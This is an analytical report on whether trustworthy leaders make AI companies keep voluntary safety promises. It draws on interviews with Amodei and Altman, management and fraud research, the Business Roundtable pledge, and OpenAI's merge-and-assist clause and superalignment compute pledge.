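# Do Trustworthy Leaders Make AI Companies Keep Their Safety Promises?

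## What the question means and how it can be tested

A safety commitment is a public or contractual promise by an AI company to do or not do something in order to reduce harm from its systems. The companies that build frontier models (AI models among the most capable of their time) have made many such promises, such as to test a model for dangerous abilities before release or to stop training if the tests go badly. Most of these promises are voluntary. The larger companies now collect them in safety frameworks, which are published rules for testing frontier models and for responding if they prove dangerous. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, published its Preparedness Framework three months later.

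AI companies write their own safety promises and can usually rewrite them. Anyone who relies on one, such as an engineer choosing an employer or a legislator deciding whether a law is necessary, has to guess whether the company will keep it when doing so is against the company's interests. An obvious basis for that guess is whether the person in charge is trustworthy. How much this helps is an open question, and so is whether boards, contracts and laws can make a company keep its promises when the person in charge can't be relied on.

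### What the people involved have argued

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, considers leaders' character very important. He led much of OpenAI's work on GPT-3, an early large language model, before leaving to co-found Anthropic. In a July 2025 podcast interview, Alex Kantrowitz asked him why someone with that much influence over the technology would leave OpenAI (The Singju Post, 2025). Amodei answered that training the model does not give you control over when to release it, how to govern the company or what the company says about itself in public. Leaders decide those things, he said, and "the leaders of a company, they have to be trustworthy people" with sincere motives. If they aren't, he argued, a talented employee is only contributing to something bad.

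Amodei was blunter in June 2026, when he said in the Bloomberg interview *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026) that disagreements over safety were normal and "not sufficient to leave" on their own. He said it was hard to stay because he felt that he could not trust someone and that their stated values were not their real ones, and because of "disturbing patterns of behavior, dishonesty". He did not name Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, in that answer, but he almost certainly meant him. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) describes memos by Amodei and other OpenAI staff that allege deceptions by Altman. Amodei also runs OpenAI's closest competitor, so he gains if people believe him.

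Altman had taken a different line in June 2023, when an interviewer at a Bloomberg conference asked whether the world should trust him. Fast Company Middle East's *Sam Altman* quotes his reply: "You shouldn't. No one person should be trusted here." He said he had no super-voting shares, which carry more votes than ordinary shares, and added, "The board can fire me." On this view the leader's character matters less, because somebody else can remove him. The board did fire Altman that November, but he was back in the job five days later. In May 2026 he testified in a lawsuit brought by Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports that he called himself "an honest and trustworthy businessperson" there. He also told the jury that the founders had not wanted any one person to control human-level AI,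 "no matter how good their intents are".

Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the directors who voted to dismiss Altman, came to doubt the board as well as Altman. They wrote in The Economist in May 2024 that if any company could have governed itself safely, it would have been OpenAI. *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024) quotes their conclusion that "self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives". *Former OpenAI board members say the company can't be trusted* (Business Insider, 2024) reports that they had once believed in OpenAI's self-governance and now wanted government regulation, though they warned that leading companies might bend the new rules to their own advantage.

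Toner and McCauley accused Altman of dishonesty, and they also blamed the pressure to make a profit. Hiring an honest chief executive would mostly solve the problem if dishonesty caused it, but an honest successor would get roughly the same results if profit pressure did. Their experience came from one company under one chief executive, so it can't separate the two causes.

Amodei doesn't think character is enough either. When Anderson Cooper of CBS asked him in November 2025 who had elected him and Altman, he replied, "No one. Honestly, no one." He also said he was deeply uncomfortable with a few people making these decisions, Fortune (2025) reported. In a January 2026 essay excerpted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he listed AI companies among the sources of risk from AI. So the dispute is over how much you can infer from good character, since nobody in it holds that character settles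 the matter or counts for nothing.

### Trustworthiness

The standard account in management research is *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995), which separates trust from trustworthiness. Trust is the relying person's willingness to be vulnerable to someone else. Trustworthiness is a quality of the person relied on, and it has three parts.

- Ability is competence in a particular domain. A superb fundraiser may be a poor judge of whether a model can help somebody build a weapon.
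- Benevolence is wanting to do good to the person who is relying on you. With a frontier model, that group includes a great many people who have never dealt with the company.
- Integrity is adherence to principles that the relying person finds acceptable. Honesty and keeping one's word are the principles that matter most here.

Most public argument about AI leaders is about integrity, but a promise can fail on any of the three. In May 2024 it came out that OpenAI's exit agreements threatened departing employees with losing their vested shares if they criticised the company. Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares, and wrote of the clause, "I did not know this was happening and I should have", as Hetzner reported. If that is exactly true, the episode is better evidence of how well he controlled his company than of his honesty, and a safety promise depends on both.

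The parts of trustworthiness can also conflict. A leader might promise to halt training at some level of danger, reach that level, and sincerely believe that a more careless rival will carry on regardless. Integrity would then mean halting, but given that belief, continuing might be the more benevolent choice. The leader could therefore break the promise without ever having lied. The belief might also be self-serving, and a leader with billions of dollars at stake is badly placed to judge whether it is.

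### The commitment problem

Economists call the general difficulty a commitment problem. A promise that was sensible to make can become burdensome to keep, and by then the person who made it has reasons to revise it. A company that promises restraint gets much of the benefit early, in the form of recruits, goodwill and perhaps lighter regulation. The burden comes later, when a model is ready but the company's rules require it to wait. By then the company already has the early benefits, so keeping the promise seems only to hold it back.

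A simple inequality shows what bears on the choice. Let K be the cost of keeping the promise when the moment comes, as the leader sees it. Let P be the penalty that other people can impose for dropping it, and W the weight the leader puts on keeping their word. The promise survives if

K < P + W.

In an invented example, an honest leader has W = 5, the outside penalty is P = 1, and everyone expects K to be about 2, so the promise looks safe. Two years later a competitor pulls ahead, K rises to 10, and the leader breaks the promise despite being as honest as before. A second leader, who puts no weight on their word (W = 0), faces the same penalty at a company where K = 0.5, and keeps the promise. An observer who compared only the outcomes would wrongly conclude that the second leader was more honest.

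Amodei has described the pressures behind K fairly openly. In the Singju Post transcript, he notes that the others would not stop even if one company were willing to slow down. In the 2026 Bloomberg interview, he said of a business model that conflicts with a company's values, "Either you betray your own values or you become irrelevant." He said Anthropic faces that choice less often because it focuses on business customers, but conceded that the choice still comes up. *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that he admitted the company struggles to balance safety with profit.

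Social media companies faced a version of this problem earlier. *The Problem of Platform Self-control* argues that the temptation of short-term profit, fear of powerful politicians and some internal conflict together prevent platforms from controlling themselves. One of its examples is Facebook's handling of misinformation from the right-wing publisher Breitbart. According to a whistleblower, when employees asked why the company did nothing, its head of policy asked whether they wanted a fight with Steve Bannon, then a powerful figure on the American right. This is one person's account of one exchange, but it illustrates how K can include political damage as well as lost revenue.

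### Kept, amended, broken

A company either keeps, amends or breaks a promise. It keeps the promise by following it while it is in force, and breaks it by not doing so. It amends the promise by openly changing it before it has to be followed.

Suppose a company promises to give outside testers four weeks with each new model before release. If the testers get four weeks, the company has kept the promise. If the company announces in March that testers will now get only one week, and the next model is ready in June, it has amended the promise. If the four-week rule is still on the company's website in June and the testers get three days, the company has broken the promise.

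The middle outcome, in which a company openly amends its promise, causes most of the arguments. When Anthropic removed the promise to pause training from its RSP in 2026, for example, one observer could call that candour and another could call it betrayal. An open amendment is compatible with honesty, since nobody is deceived about the rule now in force, but someone who took a job or dropped a bill in a legislature because of the old rule has still lost what they relied on. Leaders' integrity may therefore predict how a company drops a promise better than whether it drops it, because honest leaders under enough pressure would be expected to amend a promise that dishonest leaders would break.

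If a company changes its rules without saying so, the old promise still counts as in force, and acting against it counts as breaking it. A promise to halt at some danger level that no model has yet reached has technically not been broken, but it provides almost no evidence about whether the company keeps its promises, because the company has not yet had to give up anything to follow it.

### Devices meant to replace trust

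In the inequality, W is the leader's integrity. People who don't want to depend on W have tried six main ways to raise P or to take the decision away from the leader.

- A charter is a founding statement of purpose that directors are supposed to follow. The Economist's *OpenAI’s weird governance structure meant investors had no say* notes that OpenAI's charged its directors with representing "humanity", where most boards represent investors.
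- A board of directors can overrule or dismiss the chief executive.
- A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must by law balance profit against a stated public purpose.
- A trust puts power over the board in the hands of people who don't profit from the company; Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, elects a majority of its board.
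- A contract gives the other party a promise that it can take to court.
- A statute turns the promise into a legal duty, which the state enforces.

What someone refuses to sign can be informative too. Altman testified that in 2017 Musk wanted complete control of a proposed for-profit arm of OpenAI and said he wanted it only for the early days, but would not sign a contract to that effect, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). This is a rival's account, given under oath in a suit between the two. If it is accurate, the refusal is a better guide to Musk's intentions than the spoken assurance, because signing would have bound him to give up control later.

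None of these devices removes the need to trust somebody. Fried and Reiter observe in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* that OpenAI and Anthropic both raise billions from profit-seeking investors and then let self-appointed individuals decide how much profit to give up for the mission. The public has to trust those individuals instead of the chief executive. Statutes partly avoid this problem, but American ones are limited so far. According to Just Security, two states have enacted enforceable duties on frontier developers: California, whose SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York, whose RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Both laws make companies disclose what their models can do but don't let regulators halt a release.

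### How far a bad record should move a forecast

Suppose you think a promise has a 50% chance of holding, and then learn that the leader who made it has deceived colleagues. How far your estimate should fall depends on how much more common such deception is among leaders who break promises than among those who keep them. The numbers that follow are invented.

In a hypothetical group of 200 leaders, 100 will keep a given promise and 100 will not. There is evidence of past deception for 20 of the keepers and 60 of the others, so it is three times as common among those who break the promise. Of the 80 leaders with such evidence, 20 keep the promise, so learning that a leader is one of them lowers the chance that the leader will keep it from 50% to 25%. In odds form, 1:1 multiplied by 1:3 gives 1:3.

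A clean record raises the chance that a leader keeps the promise by less than a bad record lowers it. Of the 120 leaders with no evidence against them, 80 keep the promise, or about 67%. A bad record also lowers the chance less when the promise is easy to keep. If 90% of leaders would keep it, the same bad record lowers the chance only to 75%.

The result in this example depends entirely on the factor of three, which nobody has measured for AI companies. If commercial pressure made honest and dishonest leaders drop promises at the same rate, the factor would be one, and a leader's record would not help predict whether a company keeps its promises. Toner and McCauley's remark about profit incentives, read strictly, comes close to the claim that commercial pressure is this strong.

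A forecaster can also easily count the same evidence several times. Three independent reports of deception, each shifting the odds by a factor of three, would take even odds down to 1:27, or under 4%. But reports about one person from one workplace are rarely independent. Ortutay and O'Brien report Toner's testimony that the move to dismiss Altman began when Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder and fellow director, confided his own concerns. Her judgement and his overlap, so together they should move a forecast less than two independent accounts would.

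### What would confuse a test

The first problem is that there are few companies to compare. If someone ranked the leaders of four developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI) by trustworthiness, and ranked the companies by how well they kept their promises, the two rankings would have a 1 in 24 probability of matching perfectly by chance. If one swap between neighbours on the list is allowed, the probability rises to 1 in 6. Counting many promises for each company helps less than it seems to, because promises made by the same leader under the same pressures tend to be kept or broken together.

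Hindsight is harder to correct for. Once a promise has failed, ambiguous episodes in the leader's past start to look like warnings, though they can look different at the time. Toner says in Hetzner that Altman had an innocuous-sounding explanation for any single incident, and that the directors lost confidence only after years of such incidents. A fair test therefore uses only the track record, meaning what a leader is on record as having said and done before the promise came under strain. It must also account for who could see that record. Sutskever's 2023 memo for the board accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying." Directors could have used it then, but most customers and legislators could not.

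Pressure differs between companies too. If Amodei is right that selling to businesses creates fewer conflicts with safety than selling to consumers, Anthropic could keep more of its promises than OpenAI without having better leaders. Restraint is better evidence of a leader's character when the company gives up more for it. Amodei says that withholding Anthropic's Mythos model from the public because of its hacking ability hurt the company commercially, and that cutting off access in China cost several hundred million dollars. Those would be real tests of a leader, though both the figure and the claim of commercial harm come from Amodei himself.

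Some promises are also much easier to keep than others. In September 2026 Altman said that OpenAI should not train or deploy a model without a credible safety case, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026). An outsider would struggle to show that OpenAI had broken such a rule unless OpenAI also specified who judges credibility. A promise of four weeks of outside testing leaves less room for interpretation. A company that makes vague promises can therefore have fewer known violations than one that makes precise promises, and a simple count of kept promises would make it look more reliable.

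The most informative comparisons are of the same leader under light and heavy pressure, or of different leaders under similar pressure. Each case requires establishing what the company promised, what people knew about the leader at the time, what pressure followed, what mechanism was supposed to make the company keep its promise, and what the company then did. The AI industry has only a handful of such cases. Other industries have had far more chief executives, and far more time for evidence about their conduct to emerge.

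## What studies of executives in other industries found

Researchers in finance and accounting have studied for more than twenty years how much a company's conduct depends on who runs it. They can compare hundreds of companies and use enforcement records to identify those that broke the rules. But they have mostly measured fraud, profits and the wording of governance documents, rather than whether executives kept promises that required sacrifice. Their results therefore apply only indirectly to AI safety commitments.

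### Whether it matters who is in charge

A chief executive's character can help predict what a company will do only if the company would act differently under someone else. In *Managing with Style*, Bertrand and Schoar (2003) tested whether individual managers make such a difference. They followed just over 500 senior managers across about 600 large American companies between 1969 and 1999. Each manager had worked for at least two of the companies, for three years or more at each. The researchers estimated how much each company would normally invest, borrow or spend on buying other companies, given its history, its finances and the year. Then they checked whether departures from that norm followed managers from one company to the next. If two companies both borrowed unusually heavily under the same executive, for example, they would call that part of the executive's style.

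Adding the managers' identities to the model raised the share of variation it explained by a little over four percentage points on average. The gain was about 11 points for the number of acquisitions but only 2 for borrowing. Managers also carried some of their style from one company to the next. If a manager's first company had 1% more debt than its norm, the second tended to have about half a percent extra.

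Boards may choose executives for their styles. A board that has decided to expand will hire someone known for acquisitions, but the company would have made acquisitions anyway. Bertrand and Schoar checked this by repeating their analysis as if each manager had joined the second company three years early. The link almost vanished, so the changes came after the manager arrived. They acknowledged that a board might wait for its new hire before acting, and said they were not estimating a causal effect because companies don't pick executives at random.

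Fee, Hadlock and Pierce (2013), in *Managers with and without Style*, supported the objection with a different design, using American companies from 1990 to 2007. They looked at chief executives who left for reasons unrelated to the company's direction, such as sudden death. Policy shifted no more than usual after these departures, although it should have shifted more if each chief executive brings a personal style to the company. Policy did shift unusually far after departures that were related to the company's situation, and it shifted further when the board probably had more candidates to choose from. *Managers with and without Style* concludes that executives may well change policy, but in ways the board anticipates. The paper also found that managers' styles did not carry over to new employers, and that the standard statistical test for style effects, which Bertrand and Schoar had used,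 was inappropriate.

The two sides have not settled this. In *The Effect of Managers on Systematic Risk* (2020), Schoar, Yeung and Zuo again tracked managers between companies and found that they mattered, this time for how exposed a company is to swings in the whole market. Fee and colleagues' design isolates cause better, since a death is about as close to an experiment as this field gets. But a board that liked its late chief executive will probably look for a similar one, which would hide some of the first one's influence. All of these studies also concern investment, debt and risk, and a company could borrow the same amount under an honest executive as under a dishonest one.

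### Past misconduct and later fraud

Two studies from 2015 come closer to measuring character. In *Executives' "off-the-job" behavior, corporate culture, and financial reporting risk*, Davidson, Dey and Smith (2015) ran background checks on chief executives and chief financial officers for offences such as drink-driving, drug charges, domestic violence and traffic violations, which they took as signs of disregard for the law and poor self-control. Executives with a record were more likely to commit fraud, measured by whether the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator, later named them in an enforcement release for fraudulent reporting.

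Davidson and colleagues found that a chief executive's record of offences predicted only the executive's own conduct, not fraud by other insiders or unintentional errors in the accounts. Chief executives who owned expensive cars, boats and houses were no more likely to commit fraud themselves, but other people in their companies were, and the accounts contained more errors. Both problems grew the longer the chief executive stayed. So a leader can fail by lying, or by running a company with lax discipline in which other people lie or make mistakes. A safety commitment can fail in either way, because many employees have to carry it out.

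Background checks are expensive, which kept the samples small. The researchers also included a much higher proportion of misreporting companies than exists in the general population, so their results show which executives are more likely to commit fraud, but not how likely a particular executive is to do so. They could count only the fraud that the SEC caught. Auditors still seem to take this kind of evidence seriously. The American Accounting Association's *Do Auditors View Off-the-Clock Misbehavior by Company Leadership as a Signal* summarises research in which auditors treated leaders' personal misconduct as a sign of risk and adjusted their work accordingly.

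Biggerstaff, Cicero and Puckett (2015), in *Suspect CEOs, Unethical Culture, and Corporate Misbehavior*, judged chief executives by misconduct inside the company. A stock option lets an executive buy shares at a fixed price, usually the price on the day of the grant. Some executives in the 1990s and early 2000s backdated their options by picking the grant date afterwards, when they could see which day would have paid them best. The researchers searched data from 1992 to 2009 for chief executives whose grant dates were repeatedly and suspiciously good, and found 249. They then compared those executives' companies with others of similar size in the same industries.

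Of the companies with suspect chief executives, 8.82% engaged in fraud, three times the 2.94% rate in the comparison group. This probably understates the difference. There were 249 suspect executives, about five times as many as chance would produce, which implies that around 50 were just lucky with their dates. If those 50 committed fraud at the ordinary rate, the rate for the real backdaters was a little over 10%.

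Even so, about 91% of the companies with suspect leaders had no detected fraud. A chief executive's history of backdating options tripled the risk of fraud, but the risk remained small, so predicting fraud on that basis would usually have been wrong.

To get better evidence of causation, Biggerstaff and colleagues looked at what happened after a suspect chief executive arrived. Companies then made more acquisitions and manipulated their earnings more, mainly when the new chief executive came from outside the company. The researchers suggest that outsiders have more freedom to reshape a company's culture. But Fee and colleagues' argument about boards also applies here, because a board that wants flattering accounts may look for someone who will produce them.

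During the boom of the late 1990s, investors treated companies with suspect outside hires like any others. In the downturn that followed, those companies were 25.4% more likely to suffer a severe fall in share price, and their chief executives were significantly more likely to lose their jobs. Much of the backdating was secret, so investors in 1999 could not have used the evidence that the researchers later reconstructed.

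### Advertised integrity and the view of employees

Employees can see things about their managers that investors can't. In *The value of corporate culture*, Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales (2015) compared the values that companies advertise with what their staff thought of management. According to their 2014 summary, also called *The Value of Corporate Culture*, 85% of the large American companies in the S&P 500 had a web page about their principles, and 70% listed integrity and respect. How often and how prominently a company advertised its values had no significant correlation with its short- or long-run performance.

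The researchers measured employees' views using surveys from 2007 to 2011. According to Chicago Booth, where Zingales teaches, they relied on two statements, "Management's actions match its words" and one saying that managers do business honestly and ethically. Companies performed better when their employees agreed. In an earlier draft, *The Value of Corporate Values* (2011), the same three economists reported that the values companies advertised did not correlate with those their employees and managers held.

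This is a correlation at one point in time, and success may produce the good culture rather than the reverse, as Klein (2013) points out in *Guiso, Sapienza, and Zingales on Corporate Culture*. People at a thriving company also tend to think well of their bosses, and though the researchers tried to correct for this, they can't have removed it entirely. The comparison between the two measures is more useful than the link to profit, because it shows that employees judged their managers' honesty on something the company website didn't contain.

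Guiso and colleagues found that public companies were worse at sustaining integrity than private ones, and that the usual measures of corporate governance made little difference. If that holds more widely, a well-designed board may not make up for a chief executive whose word is unreliable.

### The Business Roundtable pledge

The largest test of voluntary promises by chief executives began in August 2019, when 181 members of the Business Roundtable, an association of the heads of major American companies, signed a statement committing to deliver value to employees, customers, suppliers and communities as well as shareholders. Many commentators saw the statement as a turning point, but Zingales called it "a marketing ploy with no real bite" (Fortune, 2021).

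Bebchuk and Tallarita (2022), in *Will Corporations Deliver Value to All Stakeholders?*, reasoned that a company that meant the pledge would write it into the documents that guide its directors. They collected more than six hundred documents from the 128 American public companies that had signed, covering the two years after the statement. In that time 105 of the companies updated their governance guidelines, and nine of those changed the language about the company's purpose. Fifty-seven kept wording that told directors to serve shareholders and mentioned nobody else. Apple updated its guidelines on the first anniversary of the statement and kept a sentence about "the long-term interests of the shareholders".

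Shareholders at 26 signatories proposed ways to implement the pledge, and all 26 companies opposed the proposals. Most told shareholders explicitly that signing had not required any change in how the company treated the other groups. None of the 128 tied directors' pay to any measure of those groups' welfare.

A year after the pledge, the Business Roundtable's president wrote that "companies have held to their commitments." In a later retrospective, the Roundtable said that more than seven million Americans had entered the middle class through jobs at leading companies between 2018 and 2022. That period starts before the pledge, and the figure doesn't compare signers with non-signers, so it can't show that signing had any effect.

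A fairer defence is that a company's guidelines are not the same as its conduct. Dammann and Lawrence (2024), in *CEOs' Endorsements of Stakeholder Values*, argue that signing is riskier for an insincere chief executive, who is more likely to act against the statement later and be shamed for it, so signing should reveal something about the person. They found that signatories had higher ratings in six of seven categories of social and environmental conduct in both 2019 and 2021. But signing clearly predicted further improvement only in the treatment of communities, with a less robust improvement in the treatment of employees. Signatories were also more likely to leave Russia after it invaded Ukraine in 2022, by 1.8 to 1.9 percentage points.

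Raghunandan and Rajgopal (2024), in *Do Socially Responsible Firms Walk the Talk?*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They found no evidence that signatories had behaved as the statement described, before or after signing, and found that signatories broke environmental and labour laws more often than their peers. The choice of measure explains some of the disagreement. Dammann and Lawrence note that Raghunandan and Rajgopal also found higher social-responsibility ratings among the signatories.

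Legal violations seem a better guide than ratings, since a regulator has to find a violation, while ratings depend partly on what companies disclose about themselves. But the Roundtable pledge was so vague that it's hard to say what would have counted as breaking it. The evidence supports the narrower conclusion that most signatories treated the pledge as requiring nothing of them. Rajgopal told Columbia Business School that without a way to hold people accountable, the best remaining pressure comes from customers, who can act only on what they can find out.

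### Traits, situations and single decisions

All these researchers assume that a person's conduct in one setting helps predict their conduct in another, an assumption psychologists have argued about for decades. In the 1920s, Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave thousands of American schoolchildren chances to cheat, lie and steal in different settings. Children who copied answers in class often didn't steal money, and the average correlation between one kind of honesty and another was only about 0.23, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. In *Personality and Assessment* (1968), the psychologist Walter Mischel reviewed this study and many later ones, and concluded that measures of personality rarely had a correlation above about 0.30 with behaviour in a particular situation.

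In *Lack of Character* (2002), the philosopher John Doris argued that few people have honesty or compassion as a general trait. Most have narrower traits, such as being honest in exams or generous when not in a hurry. One of his favourite examples was a 1973 experiment by John Darley and Daniel Batson, in which trainee priests and ministers came across a man slumped in a doorway on their way to give a talk. Help was offered by 63% of those who had time to spare and 10% of those who believed they were late.

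William Fleeson, a personality psychologist, thought both camps were partly right. He had people report how they were behaving several times a day for two or three weeks. Each person's behaviour varied so much that how they acted at one moment was a poor guide to how they acted at another, but their average over many moments was very stable. Fleeson concluded that a trait is best understood as the whole range of a person's behaviour and how often each kind occurs, and that it predicts their average behaviour much better than what they will do next.

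The arithmetic shows how much this matters for a forecast. Let r be the correlation between any two single acts in different situations, and suppose an observer knows k of a person's past acts. The average of those acts correlates with the average of k future acts at

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r),

and with one future act at

r√k / √(1 + (k − 1)r).

With Hartshorne and May's r of 0.23 and a record of 20 acts, the first formula gives a correlation of 0.86 with the next 20 acts, and the second gives 0.44 with a single act. If the scores follow a bell curve, someone in the more honest half of the group has about an 83% chance of being in that half again over the next 20 acts, and about a 65% chance on any single act. A longer record barely improves the prediction for a single act, because the second correlation can never exceed the square root of r, here 0.48. Even a record of unlimited length would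 raise the 65% to only about 66%.

A decision to halt an expensive AI model is close to a single act, so on these figures it would be hard to predict even from a very well-documented record of the leader's behavior. The figures may be too pessimistic, because chief executives differ from schoolchildren and because such a decision usually takes weeks of meetings, memos and smaller choices, which makes it more like an average of many acts than a snap reaction. But the pressure is also far greater than in most of the situations that make up anyone's record. If Doris is right about narrow traits, an observer should give most weight to the few occasions when keeping a promise meant giving up a great deal of money or power, and much less to how the leader treats colleagues on an ordinary day.

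### What carries over to AI companies

The fraud studies are most relevant to whether a leader will deceive people. An executive who commits fraud has to hide it because it is illegal, but a company can often drop a voluntary safety commitment openly. A leader's history of deception is therefore better evidence that the company will secretly break a promise than that it will openly change one.

The base rates probably also differ. Fraud turned up at about 3% of Biggerstaff and colleagues' comparison companies, but burdensome voluntary promises could easily fail half the time. A 50% risk can't triple, so the comparison has to use odds. The odds of fraud were about 3.2 times as high under a suspect chief executive. If the same ratio applied to a promise that half of ordinary leaders would drop, a leader with a comparable record would drop it about 76% of the time. Nobody has shown that the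 ratio applies, and it would be very hard to measure with so few AI companies.

Altman, Amodei, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI each helped found the AI company they lead, which makes these studies harder to apply to them. Bertrand and Schoar could not estimate the influence of managers who never changed employer, because they could not separate the manager's effect from the company's. Some of Fee and colleagues' argument also does not apply to founders, since no board picked them to carry out a plan it already had. Founders may have at least as much freedom to shape a company as the outside hires in the backdating study. *Managerial Style and Attention*, by Dessein and Santos, offers a theoretical reason to expect large effects. In their model, managers concentrate their limited attention on what they already know, so small differences in expertise can lead companies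 to behave very differently in complex environments. That would fit AI development, but the model is about expertise, not honesty.

Two of these studies' methods are easier to apply to AI companies than their numerical results. Guiso and colleagues' results suggest asking employees whether management's actions match its words, and giving little weight to the company's own account of its values. A survey of all employees would be more informative than a few public resignations, because people who leave in anger are not a representative sample of the staff. After a company announces a safety commitment, anyone can use Bebchuk and Tallarita's method to check whether its charter, bylaws or directors' pay changed to match, as long as the company publishes its governing documents.

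## OpenAI's promises on mergers and computing power, 2019–2024

In 2018 OpenAI published a charter setting out its fear that the last stage of work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, would become a race without time for safety precautions. The charter therefore included a merge-and-assist clause: if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, "we commit to stop competing with and start assisting this project." In 2023 OpenAI also promised a fifth of its computing power to research on controlling AI systems smarter than people. Altman was chief executive when each promise became hard to keep, and by the time OpenAI made the second, some of his colleagues already doubted what he told them.

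### The merge-and-assist clause

OpenAI said it would settle the specifics of the clause later, case by case, and that a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years." OpenAI would decide whether a rival was safety-conscious and whether its chances had passed 50%. A leader who didn't want to stop could easily conclude that those conditions had not been met.

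The main account of what happened to the merge-and-assist clause is Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz's investigation of Altman, published in The New Yorker in April 2026 and quoted at length in Zvi's newsletter commentary *OpenAI #16*. In 2019, while OpenAI was negotiating an investment from Microsoft, Amodei gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands. Altman agreed to the top one, which was to preserve the clause. In June, as the deal was closing, Amodei discovered a new provision that let Microsoft block any OpenAI merger. "Eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed," he recalled. By this account, Altman denied that the provision existed, so Amodei read it aloud to him and then made a colleague confirm it. Altman says he doesn't remember this.

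The contract would show whether Microsoft got the veto. Whether Altman denied it to Amodei, who was holding the text, can only be judged from the memories of the people present, and Amodei now runs OpenAI's closest competitor. Altman's answer that he doesn't remember is weaker than a denial, but an honest person might also forget a conversation from seven years earlier. If Amodei is right, Altman either didn't know an important term of a major deal or lied about it, and in both cases he was a poor person to trust with the clause.

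Even a valid veto would not have cancelled the clause. OpenAI had promised to stop competing with the other project and to assist it, and it could do both without merging, for instance by halting its own training runs and lending its researchers. Amodei's "eighty per cent" therefore looks too high. But OpenAI kept citing the clause as a safeguard, listing it in *Planning for AGI and beyond* among the ways it had tried to align its incentives with a good outcome. If Microsoft could block mergers, anyone who relied on that statement overestimated how free OpenAI was to act on the clause.

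OpenAI did once discuss merging with a safety-minded rival. Sutskever testified in October 2025 that on the weekend after the directors dismissed Altman, they talked to Anthropic's leaders about a merger that would have put Anthropic in charge. According to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, the talks were extremely brief and ended because of practical obstacles Anthropic raised. Sutskever, who opposed the idea, didn't know what the obstacles were, so we can't tell from his testimony whether a Microsoft veto was one of them.

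In June 2025 Altman wrote on his blog that "the takeoff has started", meaning the rapid approach of superhuman AI. Farrow and Marantz point out that this was arguably the moment for which OpenAI had written the clause. The following April, Altman (2026) wrote in *Our principles* that OpenAI expected periods when it would have to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" on serious safety problems before going further. He neither repeated nor withdrew the promise to stop competing, though he did promise to be transparent about changes to the company's principles. OpenAI has never visibly had to give anything up to keep the clause, so it remains untested.

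### The computing pledge

The second promise grew out of discussions in the spring of 2023. Farrow and Marantz report that Altman stopped talking about endowing a prize and argued instead for an in-house team to work on alignment, which is research on making AI systems do what people intend. OpenAI announced the team that July in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), with Sutskever and Jan Leike, the company's head of alignment, in charge. It promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date", to be used over four years, for research on aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. OpenAI thought superintelligence could arrive within the decade and might lead to human extinction.

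Farrow and Marantz wrote that the computing power was potentially worth more than a billion dollars. "20% of compute is not a small amount," Leike wrote at the time, as quoted in AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). He later told Farrow and Marantz that the promise had been "a pretty effective retention tool."

OpenAI specified the percentage but little else. Its phrase "secured to date" suggests the chips it owned or had under contract by July 2023. The South China Morning Post described the pool as power that OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", which could include chips it had yet to buy. The schedule was also unclear. A source in Kahn's *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (2024) said the team never learned whether it would get 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or perhaps 1% or 2% for three years and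 the rest in the fourth. OpenAI had also called the team its "chief basic research bet" but said it expected many teams to contribute, so it was unclear who was supposed to get the chips.

Kahn spoke to half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, and all of them said it never received close to 20% of the July 2023 total. The team had to rely on the ordinary computing budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter. Researchers could ask for extra chips between budgets, but executives routinely turned down this team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and others, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, took part in the decisions. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

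Four people who worked on or closely with the team later told Farrow and Marantz that it had received 1% to 2% of the company's computing power. A researcher added that most of this was on "the oldest cluster with the worst chips." The researchers believed OpenAI was keeping better hardware for work that made money, which OpenAI disputes. When Leike complained to Murati, she reportedly told him to stop pressing the point, because the commitment had never been realistic.

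If the promise meant 5% a year, a team with 1% to 2% was getting between a fifth and two-fifths of what it was promised. The real shortfall may have been smaller, because the estimate is a share of all the company's computing power, while the pledge covered only what OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If the total had doubled since then, 1% to 2% of it would equal 2% to 4% of the original amount, which is still under 5%. The estimate is easily consistent only with the schedule that left most of the chips for the fourth year, and OpenAI dissolved the team during the first year.

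When OpenAI announced the pledge, it named no auditor, penalty or budget rule. The pledge depended on Sutskever, who according to Kahn's sources was the only person on the team with enough influence to win arguments over chips. He lost that influence in November 2023, when he voted to dismiss Altman. He publicly regretted the vote and never returned to work after Altman was reinstated. Five of Kahn's sources said the team's access to chips then got worse, though one said it had been bad from the beginning.

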